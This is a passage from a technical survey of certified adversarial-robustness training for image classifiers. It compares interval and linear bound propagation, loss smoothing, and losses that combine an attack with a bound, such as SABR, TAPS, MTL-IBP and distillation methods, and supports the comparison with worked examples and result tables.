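Training also became more reliable with CROWN-IBP. Among eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 with a final κ of 0.5, the worst IBP network had a verified error of 97.93%, while the median was 75.59%. The worst CROWN-IBP network had a verified error of 76.66%. CROWN-IBP had this advantage partly because IBP was weak at the time. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues retuned both methods with the newer initialisation and batch normalisation, and IBP did better than CROWN-IBP at 8/255.

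CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP, less than the theoretical factor of nine, partly because it computes the linear bound only while the radius is growing. One of the larger single-processor MNIST networks trained in 17 minutes with IBP, about an hour with CROWN-IBP, and 45 hours with Wong and Kolter's relaxation, even with random projections to save time.

### Many classes and other architectures

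On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, the backward pass of CROWN-IBP has to bound 199 margins for every image. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed this factor with a technique they call loss fusion. Training needs the margins only to compute the cross-entropy loss, which is a single number. Loss fusion treats the formula inside the logarithm,

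S = 1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ), summed over all wrong classes j,

as one more layer of the network. The exponential is a curve, so straight lines can bound it over a known range just as they bound a ReLU. A single backward pass from S gives an upper bound on S, and its logarithm is an upper bound on the loss. The cost no longer grows in proportion to the number of classes. Xu and colleagues report that this made training about a hundred times more efficient, and they trained networks with linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet and on a reduced-size version of ImageNet for the first time.

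Before the auto_LiRPA library of Xu and colleagues, researchers derived and programmed linear bounds by hand for each new architecture. The library works on any network written as a computational graph, in which every node is an operation and every arrow passes on a value. It needs one bounding rule for each kind of operation. Starting at the output, it passes the coefficients of the linear bounds backward along the arrows, adds them up where branches meet, and processes a node only after everything that depends on that node. Automatic differentiation software propagates gradients in much the same way.

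Xu and colleagues used the library to train Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and DenseNet and ResNeXt image classifiers, whose layers branch and rejoin. Because weights are also inputs to the graph, the library can bound the effect of changing weights instead of pixels. They used these bounds to train a network whose loss provably changes little when its weights change slightly.

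### The loosest bound usually wins

CROWN-IBP beat IBP in 2019 mainly by starting with linear bounds and finishing with intervals. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, asked what happens when a single relaxation does all the work from start to finish. They compared five:

- **IBP**, with intervals throughout.
- **hBox**, which tracks affine layers and stable neurons exactly but uses an interval for each unstable neuron.
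- **CROWN-IBP (R)**, which is CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1.
- **DeepZ**, which uses the parallel lines of Wong and Kolter.
- **CROWN**, with its adaptive lower line.

To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained MNIST network and counted how many images each method could certify at a range of radii. The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified images against radius. They then trained new networks with each method and certified each network with the same relaxation used to train it. The last four columns give certified accuracy for convolutional networks, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

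| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

IBP has the loosest bounds and the best result in every column. Jovanović and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on the first two datasets, where only CROWN-IBP (R) on Fashion-MNIST did better than IBP, by 0.7 points.

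The comparison with hBox is especially informative because hBox is never looser than IBP, whereas for most pairs of relaxations, neither is tighter on every network. hBox can certify anything about a given network that IBP can, so the best weights for hBox must be at least as good as the best weights for IBP. If training with hBox still ends up worse, gradient descent must be failing to find those weights.

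All these experiments used large radii. At small ones the pattern is much weaker, as the CROWN-IBP result at 2/255 already suggests.

### Shrinking weights

An early explanation came from Zhang and colleagues, who conjectured that the optimiser was tightening the linear bounds simply by making all the weights smaller, which leaves the network less able to fit the data. They had trained a small MNIST network with Wong and Kolter's loss while raising the radius from 0 to 0.3, and recorded the size of the weights in its second convolutional layer. The weights did not grow, and they began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2, when verified error started to climb. With CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing and the error rose little.

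The same effect would explain why linear relaxations do well at small radii. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, CROWN-IBP overfitted, with one network reaching a verified error of 0.01% on the training images but 5.63% on the test images. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, the test error fell to 3.60%, about the same as the best result with Wong and Kolter's relaxation. So a loss that keeps the weights small can help at small radii and hurt at large ones. This doesn't explain why the optimiser would reach a cruder solution with linear bounds than with intervals. Zhang and colleagues suggested that interval propagation amounts to running a simple ReLU network of the same depth, which gradient descent handles well, whereas computing linear bounds is much more complicated.

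### Jumps and curves in the training loss

Jovanović and colleagues made this idea more precise by studying how a bound changes with the weights. They named two properties that matter for training. A relaxation is continuous if a tiny change in the weights can never make the bound jump. Its sensitivity measures how complicated the bound can be as a function of the weights.

A network with one weight shows both. Let the input x range over [−1, 1] and let

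y = ReLU(x + w) + 1.

For any w between −1 and 1, the neuron can be off, so the true minimum of y is 1. Training tries to raise the lower bound on y by changing w. The value before the ReLU has l = w − 1 and u = w + 1, and the relaxations give these lower bounds:

| w | Intervals | CROWN | Parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
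| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Intervals are exact here because there is only one neuron, so the example says nothing about tightness in larger networks. What matters is how each column changes with w.)

CROWN's bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, because u becomes larger than |l| and the lower line switches from flat to steep. Just below zero the bound is constant, so its gradient is zero and does nothing to stop another part of the loss from pushing w across the jump. Just above zero the gradient pushes w higher, although a tiny step back would return the bound to 1.

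The other partly linear methods have jumps too. CROWN-IBP (R) has the same switch as CROWN. An example for hBox is the difference between two identical neurons, both equal to ReLU(x + w). The difference is always 0, but while the neurons are unstable, hBox treats them as separate intervals, and its lower bound of −1 − w falls towards −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become stable, hBox tracks them exactly, and the bound jumps to 0. Jovanović and colleagues proved that IBP and DeepZ have no jumps for networks of any size.

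DeepZ, which uses parallel lines, has the other problem. Its bound in the example is (1 + w²)/2, which is continuous but curved, and the gradient is zero at w = 0, where the bound is worst. The square appears because the slope u/(u − l) depends on w and multiplies another expression that depends on w. In a deeper network, each layer's slopes depend on the bounds of earlier layers, so these products accumulate.

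Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the highest degree of the polynomials that can appear in a bound when the first layer's weights move along a line. Sensitivity is 1 for IBP and hBox, so their bounds consist of straight pieces. For a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons each, the paper's formulas give maximum degrees of 20,100 for CROWN-IBP (R) and 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN. These are upper limits, and the actual curves may be far simpler, but plots of the bounds on a trained MNIST network showed the predicted jumps and bends.

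IBP is the only one of the five relaxations with neither defect, which is consistent with its results. This is weak evidence, because the five methods differ in many ways. Jovanović and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test in which they deliberately loosened IBP's bounds. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount ω at each end before each ReLU. Other versions widened it by an amount between 0 and ω that jumped repeatedly as the interval's ends moved, which made them tighter than the fixed version but discontinuous. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST, averaged over four runs.

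| Damage to the intervals | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed widening, no jumps | 85.4% | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| Few jumps | 85.8% | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| 100 times as many jumps | 86.1% | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| 1,000 times as many jumps | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

The tighter versions do better if the jumps are tiny or rare. When the jumps are large and frequent, training collapses and accuracy falls to 11.3%, about what a network gets by answering "one" for every digit. Jumps alone can therefore ruin training, although this result does not show how much they contribute to the poor results of a real relaxation such as CROWN.

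Jovanović and colleagues tried many combinations of upper and lower lines to repair the relaxations, but removing one defect often introduced another or loosened the bound. For example, a version of CROWN that always used the steep lower line no longer switched at u = |l|, but it jumped at u = 0 instead. None of the modified versions outperformed IBP.

Lee and colleagues had pointed to a related property, smoothness, in 2021. Smoothness describes how much the loss varies along the optimiser's path (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*). Gradient descent relies on the loss a step ahead being close to what the gradient predicts, and a rough loss breaks this assumption. Jovanović and colleagues object that the underlying theory assumes there are no jumps, so it cannot cover hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP (R).

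### Networks that make intervals tight

The tightness scores above describe an ordinary network, but training changes the network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measured how tight interval bounds are on networks trained with different methods. Its measure, propagation tightness, is the width of the smallest box containing all possible outputs, divided by the width of the box IBP computes. A value of 1 means the interval bounds are exact.

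For two affine layers with no ReLU between them and weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the two widths are proportional to

|W₂W₁| (smallest box) and |W₂| |W₁| (IBP).

Positive and negative products can cancel before absolute values are taken when computing the smallest box, but not in IBP. Without its ReLUs, the small network computes (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. The smallest box has a radius of 2 and the IBP box has a radius of 4, so the propagation tightness is 0.5.

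It equals 1 only if nothing cancels, which requires all the paths through the hidden layer from any given input to any given output to have the same sign or be zero. The small network breaks this condition because x2 raises y through h1 and lowers it through h2. Mao, Müller and colleagues proved that under this condition, if the combined matrix W₂W₁ has d rows and d columns and the weights involved are nonzero, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100.

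They also proved that randomly initialized networks are far from this condition, and that their propagation tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. In experiments with ReLU networks, IBP training raised propagation tightness almost to 1, while training without interval bounds barely changed it. The networks with high propagation tightness were more robust but less accurate.

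This restriction on signs is a drawback of the adaptation that Gowal and colleagues had observed, in which IBP training makes a crude bound tight. The restriction hurts wide networks less, and Mao, Müller and colleagues found that adding width improved certified accuracy but adding depth did not.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and bends spoil training with tight bounds, smoothing them out should help. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing. They minimised the average loss over many slightly different sets of weights, obtained by adding normally distributed noise to the current weights. The noise affects only training, so a verifier can check the finished network in the usual way.

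In the one-weight example, the average turns CROWN's sudden drop into a slope. Close to the drop, some of the noisy weights fall on the good side, and their share grows as w decreases, so gradient descent on the average moves w back towards the drop. Balauca and colleagues proved that under mild conditions the smoothed loss has no jumps and its local minima are less sharp. The amount of noise has to be right. For a small convolutional network, they plotted the loss along one direction in which CROWN's bound had a bad local minimum. Noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ left the minimum in place, 5·10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5·10⁻⁴ flattened almost the whole curve.

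Two methods approximate the average, which cannot be computed exactly. The first, PGPE, draws 128 random changes to the weights and evaluates the loss after adding each one and after subtracting it. The differences show which directions reduce the loss. PGPE needs no gradients, and because it compares actual loss values, it can detect a jump in the loss. The second, RGS, computes ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights and averages them. It only doubles the computation per update and runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE.

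The next table gives certified accuracy for a small three-layer convolutional network on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Balauca and colleagues certified all the networks with the same complete verifier, so the relaxation used in training had no influence on the final proof. (They call the third relaxation DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN.)

| Training relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
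|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

IBP ranks first with ordinary gradients, but either kind of smoothing reverses the order and puts the tightest relaxation first. Smoothing made IBP slightly or clearly worse, as expected, since its loss had no jumps to remove.

PGPE gave the same ranking of CROWN over IBP in the three other settings, but the absolute results depend heavily on the radius:

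| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

At the two large radii, plain IBP is still the best, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 smoothing did not help CROWN. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require the stronger restrictions that IBP imposes. Some of the difference between the PGPE runs and the others may come from the starting point, because the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks and the others started from random weights.

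RGS used the same settings as ordinary training, which makes it the cleaner test, but averaging gradients does not account for jumps in the loss. In the one-weight example at w = 0.05, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the averaged bound has a slope of about −2.8, which correctly points back across the drop, while the individual slopes average about +0.7, which points the wrong way. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the correct gradient when the loss has jumps. RGS still works at least as well as PGPE in the MNIST comparison, so its benefit probably comes more from averaging out bends, or from the noise itself, than from removing jumps.

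Because RGS takes less compute, Balauca and colleagues could use it on larger networks, and they obtained the following results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP is one of the strongest losses that combine interval bounds with an attack.

| Network | Parameters | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 0.28 million | IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| CNN5 | 0.28 million | MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
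| CNN5 | 0.28 million | CROWN | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CNN5 | 0.28 million | CROWN with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |
| CNN5, wider | 1.25 million | MTL-IBP | 70.60% | 56.36% |
| CNN5, wider | 1.25 million | CROWN with RGS | 72.64% | 59.34% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 63.24% |

CROWN with RGS was the best method on both of the smaller networks, but most of its lead over IBP did not depend on smoothing. On CNN5, CROWN with ordinary gradients certified 7.8 percentage points more images than IBP, and RGS added 1.75. This left little of the paradox to explain at this small radius. The modest gain from RGS is evidence that smoothing helps, but weaker evidence that it accounts for the whole effect. Balauca and colleagues say they do not know whether jumps, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes.

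PGPE can also train with bounds that have no usable gradient, such as α-CROWN, which searches for the best lower slopes separately for each problem. On a very small MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, ordinary training with CROWN reached a certified accuracy of 68.47%, PGPE with CROWN reached 85.00%, and PGPE with α-CROWN reached 85.15%. The tighter bound added only 0.15 percentage points to the gain from smoothing, although Balauca and colleagues ran just one step of the slope search to save time.

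The computation required is the main obstacle to using these methods more widely. RGS only doubles it, but CROWN's bounds require so much that Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7 with them. In the last row of the table, a network fourteen times as large, trained with a looser loss, was certified on almost four percentage points more images than the best network trained with tight bounds. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still describe interval-based training as the approach with the best results.

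## Losses that combine an attack with a bound

A sound training loss penalizes the network for all the slack in its bounds, and tighter relaxations are hard to train with. Since about 2022, the most successful methods have kept interval bounds but reduced their influence by combining them with an adversarial attack. The attack underestimates the worst-case loss and the interval bounds overestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel, but the combined loss is no longer an upper bound on it.

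The final proof still depends only on the finished weights, but it is harder to find because interval bounds alone can prove much less about networks trained this way. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) links the change to progress in branch-and-bound. Once better verifiers could be used after training, a network no longer had to be provable with the crude bounds used to train it.

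### A small box around an attack

SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions", computes interval bounds over a small part of the perturbation box. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proceed as follows for each training image:

- Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1. The small box will have radius τ = λε.
- Run a PGD attack over the whole box and keep the point with the highest loss.
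- If a box of radius τ around this point would stick out of the original box, move its centre inwards until it fits. Call the new centre x′.
- Compute interval bounds on the margins over the small box and put them into the cross-entropy formula.

With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

In the small network y = a(h1 + h2), let a = 1 and λ = 0.2, with inputs in [−1, 1]. Suppose the attack ends at (1, 0.2), where y = 2. The small box has radius 0.2, so its centre has to move to (0.8, 0.2) to keep the box inside the input square. In this box, x1 + x2 lies in [0.6, 1.4] and x1 − x2 lies in [0.2, 1], so y ≤ 2.4. Intervals over the whole square give y ≤ 4, and the true maximum is 2. When a is trained, the small-box bound is 2.4a, so a can rise to 1.04 before the bound exceeds the permitted 2.5, compared with 0.625 for intervals over the whole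 square.

The same network shows why the loss is unsound. An attack that starts at (−0.8, 0.1) gets stuck there, as described earlier, so both neurons are off throughout the small box. The resulting bound is y ≤ 0, far below the true maximum.

Shrinking the box reduces the interval widths more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues found that in trained networks more neurons are off than on. A small box leaves most of the off neurons off, so they pass on no width, but a larger box makes some of them unstable and adds their width to the total. They proved that, with this kind of asymmetry, the average interval width after a ReLU layer grows faster than the width before it.

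Narrower intervals reduce the pressure to switch neurons off. The next table compares three networks trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 2/255. Interval bounds over the full box determine which neurons count as unstable.

| Training | Neurons on, single images | Unstable neurons, full box |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.67% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 36.5% | 65.5% |

The SABR network uses almost as many neurons as the adversarially trained one, but has far fewer unstable neurons for a verifier to split. SABR also had higher standard and certified accuracy than the IBP training of Shi and colleagues. At 2/255, Müller and colleagues reported 79.24% standard and 62.84% certified accuracy for SABR, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP. At 8/255, the gain was mainly in standard accuracy, and certified accuracy was nearly the same (35.13% against 34.97%).

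### Intervals for the first layers, an attack for the rest

SABR applies intervals to every layer but only over a small box. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which starts with the full box and stops using intervals partway through the network. TAPS splits the network into a feature extractor followed by a classifier. Interval propagation through the feature extractor gives a range for each hidden value at the split. An attack then searches the box formed by these ranges for the hidden values that make the classifier do worst.

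The box at the split contains combinations of hidden values that no image can produce, which can make the loss too high. The attack may also miss the worst combination in the box, which can make the loss too low. Suppose the small network is the second part of a larger one, and interval propagation through the first part bounds each of its two inputs to [−1, 1]. A successful attack over that square returns y = 2, while interval propagation through the second part would return 4. If no image can produce the hidden values (1, 0), or any others with y = 2, then 2 is still too high.

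The second part needs at least one ReLU layer for the attack to add anything. If that part is only an affine layer, interval bounds are already exact over the box of hidden values, so TAPS reduces to IBP.

TAPS also runs a separate attack for each wrong class, because the point with the highest loss may be classified correctly while another point is misclassified. Suppose there are three classes, and one point has margins of 0.1 against both wrong classes, while another has margins of −0.2 and 3. The network classifies only the first point correctly, but that point has the higher cross-entropy loss, 1.03 against 0.82. An ordinary attack would choose the first point and miss the error. TAPS takes the lowest margin found for each wrong class, here −0.2 and 0.1, and gets a loss of 1.14. In one MNIST setting with a single ReLU layer after the split, training with an ordinary attack reached only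 31.47% standard accuracy, while training with separate attacks reached 97.94%.

Training both parts together is the harder problem. To adjust the first part, gradient descent requires the derivative of the attack's result with respect to the ends of the hidden intervals. For the lower limit of an interval, this derivative is 1 if the attack ends exactly there, because moving the limit moves the point with it. It is 0 if the attack ends anywhere inside the interval, so most limits would get no gradient. Mao and colleagues instead use an artificial derivative, which they call a gradient connector, that falls in a straight line from 1 at the limit to 0 at the middle of the interval. COLT, an earlier method that Balunović and Vechev published in 2020, also attacked hidden values but had no gradient connector. It had to train the network in stages, which took almost two days for a four-layer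 network.

The full training loss is a product:

L = L(TAPS) · L(IBP).

The product is small if either factor is small, so training can make easy images provable with intervals and rely on the TAPS term for harder ones. A weight controls how much each factor contributes to the gradient.

Mao and colleagues compared these approximations with the exact worst case on a small MNIST network, using margins instead of cross-entropy. SABR's average error was about six times smaller than IBP's, and TAPS's was about five times smaller than SABR's. STAPS combines the two methods by sending SABR's small box through the first part of the network. This also weakens the interval term in the early layers, which TAPS alone keeps at full strength. TAPS and STAPS take more computation than SABR because they need an attack for every class, while SABR needs only one for each image.

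### Mixing losses or margins

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, asked whether such elaborate constructions were necessary. Their idea was that a good loss mainly needs an adjustable balance between the attack and the bound. They call a family of losses L(α), with α between 0 and 1, expressive if it meets these conditions:

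- L(0) is the adversarial loss and L(1) is the verified loss.
- For every α, L(α) lies between the two.
- L(α) is continuous in α and increases with it.

SABR meets the definition with λ in the role of α. De Palma and colleagues then built three simpler losses from an attack and interval bounds over the full box. CC-IBP mixes the margins and computes the loss from the result:

mⱼ = (1 − α) · mⱼ(attack) + α · mⱼ(intervals).

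MTL-IBP computes the two losses first and then mixes them:

L = (1 − α) · L(attack) + α · L(intervals).

Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to multiplying powers of them:

L = L(attack)^(1 − α) · L(intervals)^α.

To see how they differ, suppose there are two classes, the attack reduces the margin to 2, and the interval bound is −6. The attack has missed a misclassified input in the box, and the true worst-case margin is −0.5, so the true worst-case loss is 0.97. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP mixes the margins to 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 6 = 1.2, which gives a loss of 0.26. MTL-IBP mixes the losses, 0.13 and 6.00, and gets 0.71. Both are below the true worst-case loss. Other values of α give:

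| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 3.06 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

At α = 0.5, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are well above 0.97, while Exp-IBP is still slightly below it. The true margin is unknown during training, so the formulas don't show whether a loss is above or below the true value.

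MTL-IBP is never lower than the other two for the same α. For CC-IBP, this follows from the convexity of the cross-entropy loss. At α = 0.1 in the example, raising the interval bound by a small amount reduces MTL-IBP by 0.1 times that amount, but CC-IBP by only 0.023 times. The mixed margin in CC-IBP is already well above zero, so the loss can't fall much further. MTL-IBP still contains the full interval loss, which stays large until the interval bound improves. MTL-IBP therefore needs a smaller α for a similar result. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues used 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP.

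In that setting, the attack searched a box of radius 4.2/255, while the intervals covered only 2/255. The attack could find a point with a higher loss than any in the smaller box, so even the adversarial term was not strictly a lower bound on the worst-case loss there. For the same purpose, SABR multiplied the interval limits by 0.8 before each ReLU.

After careful tuning, the three simple losses and SABR gave similar results, and all of them clearly beat the earlier published figures on Tiny ImageNet. This supports the view that the adjustable balance matters more than the exact formula. The training procedure also matters. Fan and Li tried the MTL-IBP formula in 2021 as a baseline with α fixed at 0.5, and certified 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 using intervals. With the same α, De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61%. They attribute the difference to Fan and Li's stage-by-stage training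 and to their own use of the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues.

The papers disagree about whether a loss should come as close as possible to the true worst case. SABR and TAPS were both designed to do this, and TAPS comes closest. De Palma and colleagues tested the idea by training CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR networks on CIFAR-10 with several values of α, holding back a fifth of the training images. On 100 of the held-back images, they ran branch-and-bound for 15 seconds per margin to get a much tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss. They chose the networks with the lowest sum of this bound and the ordinary loss as the best. The most accurate approximation did not produce the best network at either perturbation size. The best networks came from losses that overestimated the branch-and-bound value at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

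Expressive losses can also be useful outside certification. Adversarial training with a single attack step takes little compute but can suddenly fail, leaving a network that resists the one-step attack but almost nothing stronger. In their 2024 paper, De Palma and colleagues found that Exp-IBP, tuned for accuracy under attack, prevented this failure. In some settings it matched or beat adversarial training with five PGD steps.

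### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to imitate some of a teacher network's internal values or outputs, as well as to predict the correct labels. Two papers from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as the teacher, because such networks are more accurate and resist attacks better than certified ones. In both papers, the student has the same CNN7 architecture as its teacher, and interval bounds keep the student's robustness provable.

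De Palma calls the first method CC-DIST. It matches features, which here are the activations just before the last affine layer. The teacher computes its features on the unmodified image. For the student, CC-DIST takes the features at the attack point and the interval limits over the box, then mixes them as CC-IBP mixes margins:

upper = (1 − α) · attack value + α · upper interval limit,
lower = (1 − α) · attack value + α · lower interval limit.

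The penalty for a feature is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther of these two ends. Suppose the student's feature is 1.0 at the attack point and has interval bounds [0, 4]. With α = 0.1, the mixed range is [0.9, 1.3]. If the teacher's value is 1.2, the farther end is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.09. The total loss is the CC-IBP loss plus β times the sum of these penalties. CC-IBP's mixed margins can be computed directly from the mixed features, so both parts of the loss act on the same ranges.

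Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255 it improved standard accuracy by about one point, with no clear effect on certified accuracy. De Palma also added distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP, with similar gains in standard accuracy at 2/255. Teachers without adversarial training were less effective. Increasing β at 2/255 steadily raised standard accuracy, while certified accuracy rose to a peak and then fell.

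AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, matches output probabilities instead. Its loss is

L = (1 − α) · KL(p, q) + α · L(intervals),

where p holds the teacher's class probabilities on the unmodified image and q the student's probabilities at the attack point. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of p · log(p/q), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Apart from a constant, this term is the cross-entropy loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of a single correct label.

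The change gives the student a finite target margin. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers the adversarial loss, so training keeps pushing the margin up. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, the AD-CERT term is lowest when the student's margin is log 9, about 2.2, and any larger margin increases the term. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

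The teacher's probabilities can put the first term above or below the true worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the formal definition of an expressive loss. But it has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU methods compared in all five standard settings, often by a small margin. An adjustable balance between an attack and a bound seems to be enough for high certified accuracy, even if one end of the range is not a true lower bound on the worst-case loss.

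Melis and colleagues also trained CC-DIST themselves, using Mao and colleagues' CTBENCH library and the same teacher, training schedule and verifier as for AD-CERT. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Setting | AD-CERT | CC-DIST, same set-up | CC-DIST, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% | 59.80% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60% | 34.55% | 35.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68% | 23.57% | 27.88% |

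At 2/255, AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by 5.4 points in the shared set-up, but leads the original CC-DIST result by only about half a point. Melis and colleagues suggest that CC-DIST does worse than AD-CERT because it might restrict the network more, since it uses interval bounds in both the distillation term and the CC-IBP loss. They suggest that it does worse in the shared set-up than it did originally because it might need more tuning and a different teacher. They used the original values for α and for the penalty on large weights, so they consider the teacher the main remaining difference.

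The first explanation does not fit the other measurements well. In the shared set-up at 2/255, CC-DIST had higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT (81.04% against 79.21%) and higher accuracy under attack (69.97% against 68.38%). A more restricted network would normally have lower accuracy on both measures and be easier to verify. CC-DIST's certified accuracy was about ten points below its accuracy under attack, which suggests that training did too little to tighten its interval bounds.

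Some evidence supports the second explanation at 8/255, where Melis and colleagues tried four teachers. CC-DIST's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81%. The highest figure, from a PGD teacher trained on the original paper's schedule, is close to the average of 35.05% that De Palma reported over six runs. Melis and colleagues did not repeat the test at 2/255, where the discrepancy is largest. The choice of verifier may also account for part of the gap, because De Palma used the OVAL framework with up to 600 seconds per image, while the shared set-up used α,β-CROWN with up to 400 seconds for branch-and-bound.

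Further experiments at 8/255 tested variants of the AD-CERT loss. The standard version certified 35.85% of images, compared with 35.37% when the teacher had no adversarial training and 35.03% when the teacher saw the attacked image instead of the original. These differences are small, but they are larger than the standard deviation of 0.15 points across three AD-CERT runs with different random seeds.

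Matching the teacher only on unmodified images does not transfer its robustness. Without any interval term, a student trained this way at 2/255 had 30.72% accuracy under attack, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. A student trained to match the teacher at attacked inputs reached 73.62%.

### Turning down the interval term

All these methods have a setting that controls the influence of the interval bounds, and reducing that influence has much the same effect in each. Standard accuracy rises. Certified accuracy also rises at first, if the verifier is strong enough, but then collapses.

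Mao and colleagues measured the whole range on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 by varying how much of the gradient came from the TAPS factor. The interval term's influence decreases down the table.

| Weight on TAPS | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Average verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.60% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
| 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
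| 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| 15 | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% | 42.8 s |
| 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS alone | 98.50% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 817.1 s |

(The last three rows cover only the test images that the verifier could process within two days.)

Accuracy under attack hardly changes in the lower half of the table. The networks probably remain robust on most images, but the verifier runs out of time before it can prove this. In the upper half, networks gain more from being accurate and robust on additional images than they lose from being harder to verify.

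The position of the peak depends on the verifier. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with values of λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and verified each one with intervals, a linear relaxation and branch-and-bound. At λ = 1, the three verifiers gave nearly the same results, as Gowal and colleagues had found for IBP. As λ fell, the share of images certified by intervals dropped quickly, and the share certified by the linear relaxation dropped more slowly. The share certified by branch-and-bound rose at first, then fell once λ became too small.

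The perturbation radius matters for the same reason. De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 near α = 0.5 at a radius of 8/255, where branch-and-bound is less effective. At 2/255, the best α for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP was 0.01 or lower. Melis and colleagues observed the same rise and collapse with AD-CERT on Tiny ImageNet as they reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005.

A low training loss is therefore no longer evidence that the specification holds. A value below log 2 rules out errors in the box only if the loss is sound. In the two-class example, CC-IBP at α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.26, below log 2, although the box contains a misclassified input. Losses from different methods are not comparable either. Müller and colleagues compared a SABR network with an IBP network, each on the box size used to train it, and the SABR network had a much lower loss. Over the full box, its interval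 loss was much higher than the IBP network's.

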